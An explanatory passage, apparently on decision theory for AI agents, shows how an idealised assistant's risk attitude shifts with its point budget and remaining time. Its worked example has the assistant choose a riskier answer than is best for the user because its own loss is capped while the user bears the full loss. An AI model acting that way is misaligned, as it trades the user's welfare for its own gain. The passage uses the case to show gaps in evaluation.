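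| Reply | Possible results | Expected points | Expected points for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant has only 10 points to lose, so a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10. It gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user, who bears the full loss.

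With more time left, the same assistant becomes cautious. If it has 20 points and 100 replies left, its best first move is to ask for more detail. This earns only one point, but with 21 points it can then give a moderate answer and continue even if it loses 20. With a large enough budget, it ignores the danger and maximises expected points.

These calculations describe an ideal agent that nobody designed to like or dislike risk. Its goal stays the same, but it looks reckless, timid or neutral depending on its budget and remaining time. A test that offers one gamble at a time would miss this, even if the agent answered every question honestly.
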